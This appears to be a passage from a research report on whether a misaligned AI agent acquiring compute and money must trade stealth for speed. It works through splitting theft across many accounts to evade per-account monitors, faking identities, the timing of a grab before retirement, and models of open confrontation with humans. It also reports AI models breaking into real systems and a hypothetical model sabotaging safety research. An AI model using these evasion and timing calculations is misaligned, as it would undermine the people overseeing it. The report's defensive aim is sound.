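The square-root limit applies to a single account. An agent can take more by using many accounts, or many copies of itself, and taking a little through each. Premise 3, that the agent must still choose between stealth and speed, is the weakest of the five premises. A human fraud ring has to recruit people, pay them and trust them not to talk, but an agent can copy itself or have one copy run many accounts. Copies with the same weights will probably have the same goals.

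### Checking accounts one by one or together

Take the cloud provider from the previous section, where honest use of an account varies by σ = 100 GPU-hours a day, and let the agent take resources through k accounts instead of one. Assume that honest use varies independently in each. A monitor that checks every account separately limits the agent to cσ√n per account over n days, so in total the agent can take

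kcσ√n

A monitor that adds the accounts together does much better. The stolen amounts add up in full, while a busy day in one account partly cancels a quiet day in another. The standard deviation of the combined total is σ√(kn), and the agent can take only

cσ√(kn)

Separate checking therefore lets through √k times as much. With c = 1, the limits for a single day are as follows.

| Accounts | GPU-hours a day, accounts checked separately | GPU-hours a day, accounts checked together |
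|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

With 10,000 accounts, the agent can take a million GPU-hours in one day without any account looking very unusual. That is 100 times what it could take if someone monitored the accounts together. The agent can therefore be both fast and hidden, which contradicts the argument that it must choose between stealth and speed.

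An agent can still split its taking across accounts under pooled monitoring, but it needs many more of them. To take m times what it can safely take from one account, it needs m accounts if each is checked separately and m² if the records are pooled. For example, if it can safely take 100 GPU-hours a day from one account, taking 10,000 a day requires 100 accounts under separate checking and 10,000 under pooled checking. The difference matters only if accounts take money or effort to get. So an agent can be both fast and hidden unless identities are hard to get or somebody pools the records, and each defence makes the other more effective.

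Even a crude method of pooling data across accounts, such as counting alarms, helps the provider detect theft. Suppose the provider accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each account each day. Then 10,000 honest accounts set off about 500 alarms a day, give or take 22. If the agent takes 100 GPU-hours from every account, the total rises to about 2,600. Anyone who counts the alarms will know that something is wrong, but not which accounts are responsible. For small thefts spread evenly, counting alarms is a little less than half as sensitive as adding up usage. The agent can therefore take the million GPU-hours in the table only if nobody compares the accounts, most plausibly because they are with different companies.

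In other ways the model overestimates the defender. It assumes that the monitor knows which k accounts to add up. If the agent uses 10,000 accounts out of a provider's million and the provider can only add up all of them, the agent can take 100,000 GPU-hours a day instead of 10,000. Honest customers also tend to be busy at the same times, so their variation cancels out less. If each pair of accounts has a correlation of just 0.01, the combined noise of 10,000 accounts is about ten times what the model assumes, and the agent can take about ten times as much.

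The model also fits an agent that skims from accounts with honest owners. An agent that opens its own accounts has no honest use to mask its taking, but it hardly needs any, because each account can use as much as an ordinary new customer does. If the provider added up usage across all accounts, it would see only welcome business growth. To notice the agent, the provider would have to find links between the accounts, such as a shared payment card, a shared device or jobs that start at the same moment.

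### Structuring in banking

Banks have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. US law requires them to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers spread their cash over several days or accounts to avoid the report. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recounts that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985, a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led to more evasion by customers, who had little reason to evade the rules while few banks were reporting.

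Congress then made structuring a crime in itself. Otherwise, anyone could have legally avoided a report by splitting a large deposit into several below the threshold. The offence depends on the person's purpose. Someone who divides $90,000 into ten deposits to avoid a report is guilty even if the money is clean, but a shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it every evening is innocent.

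Nobody knows how often banks catch structuring, because successful structuring leaves no report to count. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money over suspected structuring. Where the source of the money was clear, the owners had earned it legally in about nine in ten cases. Banks and investigators can evidently find deposits that stay just under a known threshold, but many of the people who make them are not the launderers the law targets. A careful launderer would presumably look less suspicious than a restaurant owner who keeps deposits small to avoid paperwork.

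An agent does not fear prison, so a ban on structuring would deter it only through any humans who help it. A ban could still help a cloud provider by letting it suspend a group of accounts for splitting a workload, without first proving what the workload was for.

### Structuring in computing

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers how a developer might evade rules that apply to very large training runs. The developer could train a model in stages, using a different account or provider for each. It could also run several parts at once and have them exchange updates, or disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

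The method depends on five assumptions. The first is that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training. The second is that these providers can measure how much computing each job uses and how much data passes between machines, without reading the customer's code. The third is that they can verify who their customers are. The fourth is that they can report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, though such reporting so far happens only in part. The fifth is that developers want to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

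The detection has two steps:

1. The provider compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ total operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report. The lower figure is meant to catch the pieces of a larger run.
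2. For each customer, the provider goes through every period of time and adds up the suspicious jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up jobs that ran side by side and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or the combined rate is too high, an inspector takes a look.

The threshold on the rate catches a run split into stages, because the developer still has to work fast enough to finish on time, however many stages there are. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold so low that training a frontier model beneath it would take at least three to four years. They regard preventing such training altogether as infeasible and count a delay of three years or more as "effectively safe". They want to force developers to choose between stealth and speed, the same choice this report considers for a misaligned AI agent.

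Seferis and Fist defend the method by reasoning through possible evasions, and they report no experiments. They argue that a disguised job would still cross the thresholds, because fake activity can only add to what the job uses. They also argue that splitting a run into parallel parts would not evade the method, because the parts must exchange enormous amounts of data. They accept that the method would fail if the parts could train almost independently. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 had already cut the communication about 500-fold, but with only four servers of eight H100 chips each and models of at most a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist think that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave a detectable flow of data in a frontier run.

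Disguise may be easier than they suggest. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that a customer could change a job's pattern by using less efficient methods, though this might cost too much in a run worth tens of millions of dollars. Researchers have trained software to distinguish ten kinds of AI model by how they use hardware, with 95% accuracy. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a real data centre has. Heim and colleagues also think even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

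The method is poorly suited to detecting a misaligned agent for two reasons. It sorts jobs by customer before adding them up, so an agent with 50 convincing identities looks like 50 customers. It is also designed to detect much larger workloads. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly a thousand H100 chips running at full capacity. In the estimates discussed earlier, an agent needed only 64 to 96 such chips to run one copy of a large model. Even if a provider correctly linked all of an agent's accounts, the agent would stay well below the threshold if it only wanted to keep running or make a few copies of itself.

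A lower threshold forces an evader to split its work into more pieces. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this effect in a proposed international agreement under which owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. An evader could spread its training over many clusters below that limit and connect them over the internet. In MIRI's simulations, adding a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per cluster nearly doubles the evader's cost and forces it to use five times as many clusters. The network would then need tens of thousands of clusters, and technicians would have to visit each one.

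Splitting an operation into more pieces raises the chance that at least one is discovered. If each computing cluster independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being discovered, an evader with 10,000 clusters has a 63% chance of losing at least one, and an evader with 50,000 has a 99.3% chance. How much this matters depends on whether one discovery leads to the others. MIRI expects it might, because clusters that train a model together have to exchange data, which inspectors could trace. Accounts that each run a separate copy of an agent, or each earn a little money, have much less need to communicate, so a provider might close one and learn nothing about the rest.

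### What an identity costs

The cheapest identities cost very little. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks the price of getting a fake account past the text-message check that many online platforms use. In the year to July 2025, the average price was about $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan.

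Prices like these do little to strengthen a cap. In the earlier example of a capped provider, the agent needed 100 accounts to get 1,000 units in a day. Those accounts cost $26 at the US price. If the units are GPU-hours at $2 each, the agent pays $2,000 for the computing, and the accounts add only 1.3%. At the Japanese price they would add about 25%, which an agent in a hurry might well accept. It could also reuse the accounts the next day if nobody had closed them.

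But a text-message check is the weakest kind. An account that can rent AI chips usually needs a working payment method, and may need an identity document or proof that a company exists. Those surely cost more to fake than a phone number, though the Cambridge prices don't show how much more. Egan and Heim point out that customers placing very large orders usually have to negotiate with a sales team, and that the provider may already check them to make sure it gets paid.

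Document checks also have weaknesses. Heim and colleagues mention websites that claim to use neural networks to produce plausible photographs of fake identity documents, and expect that similar methods could produce fake business papers. The job postings described earlier suggest that an agent can also pay a real person to pass the check, so that the document is genuine but the person it identifies is not the real customer. Agents' recorded behaviour provides some evidence of how well they get through identity checks themselves.

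### Identifying the customers of cloud providers

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government make computing providers identify their largest customers, as banks must. A provider would establish who owns and runs the customer's company, ask what the computing is for, watch for use that doesn't fit the answer, and report high-risk customers to the government. It would warn customers as they approached the threshold for these checks, for example at 50% and 80%, and cut off anyone who crossed it without completing them. Providers would also share information to catch customers who split their purchases among several providers.

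The threshold would be about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, a leading model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below this or far above it, so few would gain much from splitting. That seems reasonable for AI developers, but a misaligned agent would usually be among the many customers far below the threshold, where the full checks don't apply.

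A footnote in the proposal describes an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, perhaps to replicate itself, and suggests that providers make sure anyone with access is a legitimate legal entity. Against such an agent, the more useful part of the proposal is a two-tier system, with light identity checks for all customers and thorough ones only above the threshold. A light check would not stop a capable agent, but it would attach a name, a payment method and some history to each account, which pooled monitoring needs to find links between accounts.

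Heim and colleagues describe this as providers acting as record keepers. They list three uses for the records: following trends in AI development, linking computing use to real people and companies, and working out after an incident what happened and who was responsible. Providers already collect most of the data for billing and maintenance, but its reliability varies. A customer can fake much of its identifying information, including its name, address and internet location, but it is very hard or impossible to fake how many chips it rented and for how many hours, because the provider measures this itself. A provider can therefore trust its figures on how much each account used much more than its information on who used it, and it needs that less reliable information to decide which accounts to add together.

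In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule much closer to universal identification. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would make US providers of rented computing verify every foreign customer before opening an account, with no minimum size and no exception for free trials. Providers would have to record each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to access the service, and keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. By late 2026, the department had apparently neither finalised nor withdrawn the rule.

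The proposal exempts accounts whose customers and owners are all American, so an agent could avoid most of the rule by using a borrowed US identity. Providers would have to make reasonable efforts to confirm a claim to be American, but the rest of the rule would not apply once the agent passed that check. The proposal would also restrict who can see the records, though providers might be able to pool some of them under an exception for sharing threat information with other US providers.

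A different US rule does count split workloads together. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers exports of advanced AI chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a company can't necessarily avoid it by spreading its work across several sites.

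The rule also gives companies a strong reason to find out who their customers are. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre does not provide enough information to show that it complies, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that suppliers may also need to know about their customers' customers. WilmerHale questions whether the government has the legal authority for all of this, because a bill that would have provided it has not become law.

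These provisions show that a government is willing to add up computing use across sites and to check who is behind the immediate customer. But the rule covers only companies from particular countries. An agent that rents 80 chips in the name of a Dutch start-up falls outside it on both counts.

### Objections to pooling, and the replies

Checking customers can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the department's 2024 proposal potentially burdensome and noted that it would also cover services that do little computing for their customers, such as those that translate domain names into internet addresses. An industry group also objected in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure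 Coalition* (2024), noting that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. Such firms have fewer customers to share the cost of a compliance department, so strict rules could drive business to the largest providers.

Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would affect only a few very large customers and a few well-resourced providers. That is a good answer for a scheme about frontier training, but it doesn't apply to misaligned agents. The scheme imposes little burden because it leaves small customers alone, and an agent that splits its purchases looks like many small customers. For premise 3 to hold for agents, defenders have to collect at least some records on ordinary accounts and accept more of the burden.

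Privacy is a harder problem. A shared record of who rents computing power, and how much, would reveal trade secrets and could become a tool of surveillance. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order access to between 42,000 and 43,996 Microsoft accounts, and that Europe's top court has struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Foreign customers who distrust a US scheme could move to providers elsewhere, and so could the agents it was meant to catch. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report customers based in allied countries to those countries' governments, and that countries agree on common standards, as they have against money laundering.

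Providers could also limit what they reveal by sharing totals and leaving out the customer's code and data. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing legal names with customer identifiers. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. It would catch a customer who registered with two providers under the same company number. But an agent that used a different identity with each provider would have no matching entry unless it reused something else, such as a payment card. To find such a match, the providers would have to compare more kinds of data, including some that reveal more about honest customers.

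Competition law could also be an obstacle, since it restricts what rival companies may tell one another. Egan and Heim cite a statement by US authorities that sharing information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns if the arrangement is well designed, and they recommend similar guidance for computing. Until such guidance exists, providers could start by sharing only how many alarms their systems raise each day, which would reveal nothing about individual customers. These counts could show that an agent was taking resources from thousands of accounts at once, but investigators would still have to find the accounts.

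## What waiting costs a misaligned agent

Even if pooled records and expensive identities force the agent to choose between stealth and speed, defenders gain little unless premise 4 also holds and waiting leaves the agent worse off.

### A two-year example

Suppose an agent can either grab what it needs at once, succeeding with probability p, or gather it over 24 months. Each month of the slow plan carries a probability h that somebody discovers the agent or that something overtakes it, such as a newer model replacing it. If the risk is the same every month, the slow plan succeeds with probability (1 − h)^24.

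| Monthly risk h | Chance that the slow plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79% |
| 3% | 48% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 8% |

If success is equally good and failure equally bad under both plans, the agent does better by going fast whenever p is above the figure on the right. An agent with a 30% chance of a successful grab should wait if h is 3% and grab if h is 10%.

The prizes may differ, however. Let F be what the resources are worth to the agent if it gets them quickly and S what they are worth if it gets them slowly. Going fast is then better when

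p × F > (1 − h)^24 × S

In the earlier GPU example, the most patient thief worth worrying about took 2.3 times as much as the hasty one. If S is 2.3 times F and h is 3%, the slow plan is worth about 1.1F, which is more than a fast grab that is certain to succeed. At h = 10%, it is worth only 0.18F. An impatient agent that discounts gains by 3% for each month of delay lowers the slow plan's value as much as a 3% monthly risk would. With both the discount and the risk at 3%, the slow plan is worth 23% of S instead of 48%.

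The agent probably doesn't know h, and this makes waiting more attractive. If it thinks 1% and 10% a month are equally likely, its chance of completing the slow plan is the average of 79% and 8%, or about 43%. If it knew that h was 5.5%, the average of the two risks, its chance would be only 26%.

The agent can also start slowly and switch to a fast grab later. Suppose the 10% monthly risk consists of a 7% risk of replacement, which the agent hears about in time to act, and a 3% risk of discovery, which it doesn't, and that a fast grab works 20% of the time whenever it is made. Starting slowly and grabbing only on news of replacement then succeeds about 21% of the time, 8% from finishing the slow plan and 13% from the late grab. That is slightly better than grabbing at once, even though grabbing at once is much better than a slow plan with no option to switch, which succeeds only 8% of the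 time. Defenders should therefore watch most closely for a sudden grab when a developer announces that it will retire a model.

### Replacement and stronger rivals

*Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about bargaining with misaligned models that act strategically but are too weak to seize control themselves. It describes a hypothetical model in 2028 that sabotages safety research in small ways and finds several security holes, but never finds an opportunity worth the risk of getting caught. Nine months later, its developer deploys a stronger misaligned model, which eventually takes over.

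The first model gains from this only if the second has the same goals or rewards it. Redwood Research doubts that it can count on either. Two misaligned models may well have different goals, especially if developers change the training data between them, and they can't agree on a reward in advance because the second doesn't exist yet. The first model could try to shape its successor's goals during training, but its own developers failed to give it the goals they wanted, and it would also have to work in secret. Redwood concludes that such a model has poor alternatives to a deal with its developers, in which it would reveal its misalignment or stop its sabotage in exchange for money spent on its behalf.

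Extra caution does not protect the agent from replacement. In the example with a 7% risk of replacement and a 3% risk of discovery, the agent could take resources at half the speed to attract less attention. The plan would then take 48 months, and even if discovery became impossible, the chance of finishing it would fall from 8% to 3%. This is the strongest support for premise 4, because slowing down can reduce the risk of discovery but increases the agent's exposure to replacement.

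An agent that has copied its weights to outside servers avoids retirement, but it still faces competition. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* draws on theories of why states fight. A state that is losing power relative to a rival has a reason to attack early, while the rising state gains by waiting. One of Goldstein's examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was intended to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Fast shifts in power are more dangerous than slow ones because they leave the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach a settlement.

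Goldstein treats AI systems as the rising side and humanity as the declining one. That may be right for AI as a whole, but any particular model becomes weaker relative to its successors. An escaped agent running on last year's weights has to compete for money and computing power with newer models, some of which may be looking for it. The theory therefore implies that a single model has a motive to act early, even if AI systems in general would do better to wait.

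### Old records and better detectors

Waiting also gives investigators time to review what the agent has already done. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, the AI company Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its review of 141,006 test runs, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed the break-ins.

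That search missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

These cases show that a developer can find an old intrusion once it has a reason to look, but they are weak evidence about an agent that hides, because Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. Its newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning would also have missed the worst of the incidents, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the whole environment as simulated.

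A mathematical model by EleutherAI, an AI research group, helps explain why old records are more vulnerable than current activity. In this model, the share of misbehaviour that overseers find is

coverage / (coverage + evasion)

where coverage stands for the accumulated tools for detecting and fixing misbehaviour, and evasion for the accumulated ways in which misbehaviour escapes them. Suppose coverage is 3 and evasion is 7, so overseers find 30%. If both double, they still find only 30% of what happens now. But evasion in the old records stays at 7, so the new tools find 6 out of 13, or 46%, of the old misbehaviour. EleutherAI found some support for this in Anthropic's published model reports, where newer tests revealed more misbehaviour in the same old model.

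For the agent in the 24-month example, this means that h may not stay constant. In month 20, investigators can discover anything the agent did in that month or the previous 19, using better tools than they had at the time, but only if somebody has kept the records. If a cloud provider deletes its logs after 90 days, most of the evidence will be gone before the plan is finished. The two-year retention period in the proposed US rule for cloud providers would cover all 24 months.

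### What makes waiting cheap

A stored copy of a model's weights does not age and costs very little to keep, but running the model is expensive. At the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier, 64 chips, the low end of Greenblatt's estimate, would cost about $93,000 a month, or $2.2 million over two years. An agent that earns less than this can't afford to stay active while it waits. It could shut down and leave only a stored copy, but then a person or another program would have to restart it at the right moment.

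An agent inside a company doesn't have to pay for servers, because the company does. If people keep giving AI systems more authority over budgets, code and research, the agent may also eventually receive much of what it would otherwise have to steal. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned model's prospects improve drastically once AI can carry out AI research without human help, partly because humans would then oversee much less of the work.

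But the authority will go to whichever models are in use at the time. An agent that expects to be retired next year gains little from the trust people will place in AI in three years, unless its successors share its goals. Growing reliance reduces the disadvantage of waiting mainly for agents that expect to remain in use, or that care about AI systems gaining power in general.

### A model of open confrontation

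In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when a misaligned agent would openly seize control instead of continuing to work under human oversight. While it keeps working, the agent earns one unit of reward at each time step, and humans then shut it down permanently with a fixed probability h. If it instead confronts the humans, it forgoes that step's reward and loses a further C units once, but earns one unit at every later step with no further risk of shutdown.

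The agent's patience is measured by a discount factor d between 0 and 1, which is what a unit of reward one step from now is worth today. The two options are then worth

staying under oversight: 1 / (1 − d(1 − h))

confronting: d / (1 − d) − C

With d = 0.99 and h = 1%, staying is worth about 50 units and confronting is worth 99 − C, so the agent confronts if C is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. With d = 0.9 and h = 10%, it confronts only if C is less than about 3.7. When C is zero, the agent confronts if d is greater than 1 / (1 + √h), which is about 0.91 for a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. An agent with d = 0.5 would not confront even if C were zero and the risk were 50%, because confronting is worth 1 unit to it and staying is worth 1.33.

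Saklakov then considers how the humans would respond. If both sides know that the agent would lose nothing by confronting the humans, peace is unstable, because the humans do better to shut the agent down first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI expects them to try to shut it down. Saklakov concludes that a capable misaligned agent with a long time horizon will confront humans by default.

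That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p and that failure leaves the agent with nothing. With d = 0.99, h = 1% and no cost, the agent should confront only if p is above 51%. If the risk of shutdown rises to 10% per step, the threshold falls to 9%. So even a patient agent will act openly at very poor odds if it expects to be shut down soon.

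Saklakov also assumes that waiting never improves the agent's odds or lowers its costs, and acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex otherwise. Even a small improvement can make waiting the better choice. With d = 0.99, h = 1% and no cost, an agent with an 80% chance of success does better to wait a step if that raises its chance above 80.6%. An agent whose abilities or access are growing could postpone the confrontation for a long time.

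Saklakov's model leaves out slow acquisition. An agent that does not confront does its work without secretly gathering anything. Its risk of shutdown never ends unless it confronts, so a patient agent acts sooner to end that risk. In the 24-month example, the agent can also end the risk by completing the slow plan, so patience makes waiting more attractive.

### How the threat of termination changes an agent's attitude to risk

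An agent that is running out of time may gamble even if its designers didn't build it to seek risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies an agent whose budget grows with each gain and shrinks with each loss. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and earns nothing more. The agent tries only to maximise its total expected reward.

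One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's patience. The assistant can give three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Possible results | Average | Average if the assistant can lose at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

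The moderate answer is best on average, and the assistant gives it when its budget is large. With a budget of 10 and one round left, it chooses the extreme answer because it can lose no more than 10. With the same budget and many rounds left, it asks for more detail because staying in the conversation is worth more than any single gain.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove versions of this pattern for a wide class of problems. Agents with few resources are cautious when they have a long future ahead and reckless when they have a short one. Raising the penalty for a disaster does not help, because the agent already expects to lose everything it has. To steer it away from the gamble, its designers have to make a safe alternative more rewarding.

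The same reasoning suggests that friction will affect agents differently depending on how long they expect to last. Friction keeps agents poor, which makes an agent with years ahead of it more careful and so more likely to acquire resources slowly. An agent that expects to be retired next week has little to protect, and being poor gives it even less reason to hold back. But the theory assumes a perfectly rational agent with a single resource and known probabilities, and real agents may not follow it as closely.

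### Planners and score-seekers

The discussion so far assumes a planner that can compare outcomes months or years apart, but many misaligned agents may not be like this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts "classic schemers", which want lasting control over resources, with fitness-seekers, which want to do well in training and evaluations. A common kind of fitness-seeker cares only about its score on the current task.

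Such an agent can act only during the task, so it can't wait for humans to trust it with more power. It also has little reason to care whether someone catches it next month, unless developers train it to. It will take extra computing power now if that would raise its score, and hide the theft only from checks that could affect the score. Redwood Research therefore expects people to notice misbehaviour by these agents early.

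Slow acquisition is worthless to a score-seeker if it takes longer than the task. In the 24-month example, S is zero, so no value of h would make a score-seeker wait. But friction can be more effective against a score-seeker than against a planner. A two-day hold on a purchase delays a planner but stops an agent whose task ends tonight. Friction works here by blocking the agent, not by forcing it to choose between stealth and speed.

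The distinction between score-seekers and planners is not always sharp. A score-seeker whose task lasts several months has more time to gather resources gradually and more reason to avoid detection before the end. Redwood Research also describes agents that want developers to keep deploying them. These agents must avoid looking dangerous for as long as they want to stay deployed, so they behave much more like planners.

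Developers may also turn one kind into the other by accident. If they repeatedly train models to stop misbehaving in ways that people notice, they may favour models that misbehave only when nobody will notice. Redwood Research warns that this could select for more patient and ambitious motives. A developer that sees less open misbehaviour after such training can't conclude that the choice between stealth and speed no longer matters, since more of its models may now be able to make that choice.

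### Rapid progress and the effect of a pause

At the pace of AI progress in 2026, two years looks like a long time for a misaligned agent to wait. The incident that Anthropic traced to January involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By September, Anthropic was calling that version an older model, trained on a significantly different mix of tasks, and was testing Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An agent that began a 24-month plan in January would have had much stronger competitors within eight months. If a successor had a one-in-eight chance of ending the plan each month, the plan would succeed only about 4% of the time, even with no risk of discovery.

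This probably overstates the danger to the agent, because a new model does not always displace the old one. Some customers keep using older models, and an escaped copy can keep running after its developer has retired the original. But the agent's competitors would also grow in number and skill. EleutherAI measures AI labour by how much it contributes to building further AI. On a simple extrapolation, that labour would take about 1.4 years to grow from equalling the human contribution to ten times as much. An agent that started its plan when the two were equal would still have more than seven months to go when AI labour reached the tenfold level.

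A pause in development would remove much of this pressure. For the agent facing monthly risks of 7% for replacement and 3% for discovery, a pause lasting all 24 months would eliminate the risk of replacement and raise the slow plan's chance of success from 8% to 48%. A six-month pause would raise it only to about 12%.

Slower progress also has advantages for defenders. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities because a slower shift in power gives both sides less reason to strike early. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowing of frontier development so that safety and security research can keep up. In the example, a long pause makes an agent with a 20% chance of success prefer waiting to a fast grab. Whether defenders benefit overall depends on how well they can detect an agent that takes resources slowly.

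EleutherAI gives some reason to think that defenders could use the time well. It estimated that in the ending of the scenario *AI 2027* where developers slow down, progress falls to about a tenth of its former pace and safety effort rises about tenfold. It judged that this could plausibly make detecting and correcting misbehaviour 30 times more productive. In its model, that would hold misaligned work to just over 10% of AI labour, even if AI systems produced misaligned successors at a very high rate. EleutherAI calls the inputs to this calculation deeply imperfect. Defenders need a much smaller improvement in the two-year example. If they used the pause to raise the monthly chance of discovery from 3% to 10%, the agent's chance of completing the slow plan would fall back to 8%.

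## Concentrated and diffuse failures

The argument for a forced choice classifies misbehaviour by speed, but researchers who design safeguards for AI systems more often classify it by the number of bad actions it takes. A concentrated failure is serious harm done through a few actions, each of them strong evidence of bad intent, such as an agent emptying a company's bank account in one transfer. A diffuse failure is serious harm that requires many actions, each only weak evidence of bad intent, such as an agent adding a dollar to every invoice for years.

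Taking resources quickly often causes concentrated failures and taking them slowly often causes diffuse ones, but not always. Friction therefore doesn't sort misaligned agents neatly into two kinds that each need only one kind of safeguard.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described what he called a low-stakes setting, in which any small set of an AI system's decisions matters little. People in this setting care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

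The formal version has an AI system make T decisions in a row. Let U(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system outputs y now and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. The definition uses two more quantities:

- ρ is the largest difference that any single decision can make to U.
- k is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before retraining on a given decision can change its behaviour.

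The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

ρ × k × √T

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates this definition and calls a setting low-stakes when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake. ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it.

Suppose an AI system approves a company's purchases, the worst possible decision costs $100, and retraining takes effect after 50 decisions. If the system suddenly starts to misbehave, it can cost the company at most $5,000 before the first correction. Ignoring constant factors, the formula allows a total loss of $5 million over a million decisions, or $5 per decision, and $50 million over 100 million decisions, or 50 cents per decision.

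Retraining works here because the company doesn't have to foresee the situations in which the system will go wrong. The system may behave badly for a while in an unfamiliar situation, but its bad decisions become training data that change its behaviour. Each loss is small, and the total is the sum of the losses from single decisions, because U already assumes good behaviour afterwards. Researchers have proved that a standard training method keeps such a sum to the order of √T over T decisions when the problem is convex, meaning that the error has no false low points where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't meet that condition, but Christiano expected a similar result for them on heuristic grounds.

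The result also needs a training signal that recognises every error. Buhl and colleagues, who use the low-stakes setting to argue that a company could safely let an AI system do research inside an isolated data centre, allow for mistakes that the signal misses in up to a fraction ε′ of decisions. The loss is then of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T

Suppose that in 1% of decisions in the purchasing example, the system makes a mistake that the signal misses. Over a million decisions, these mistakes cost up to $1 million, less than the $5 million from errors that retraining corrects. But the second term, which covers the missed mistakes, grows in proportion to T, so it overtakes the first after 25 million decisions and reaches $100 million after 100 million. Diffuse failures belong mostly to this second term. Even when stakes are low enough to prevent a sudden disaster, small harms can accumulate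 without anyone recognising them as harms.

The setting also stops being low-stakes if many copies run at once. If retraining takes a day and one copy makes 50 decisions a day, 10,000 copies make 500,000 decisions before the first correction. The worst possible damage that day rises from $5,000 to $50 million, although no single decision is more dangerous. Buhl and colleagues therefore want evidence that a developer can update all copies of a model effectively.

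### How many bad actions the harm requires

Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* separates failures that an AI system can cause in a few actions or a short time from failures that mostly require it to behave badly in many actions, and treats the difference as a matter of degree. A research post on Anthropic's alignment blog similarly describes concentrated threats, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company, as needing only a few subversive actions, and diffuse threats as catastrophic only when repeated over time.

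Both versions combine the number of actions with time, whereas Buhl and colleagues use only the number of actions. They define Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. A failure with Z = 1 is as concentrated as possible, and one with Z = 10,000 is very diffuse.

Whether a given Z is safe depends on how many bad actions the system can take before somebody intervenes. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions in a session and training has held bad actions to one in a thousand, so it takes about ten bad actions per session. If the harm needs 100 bad actions, one session is safe even if the system chooses its ten as cleverly as possible. But the same error rate doesn't protect against harm that needs only one bad action, and Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails there.

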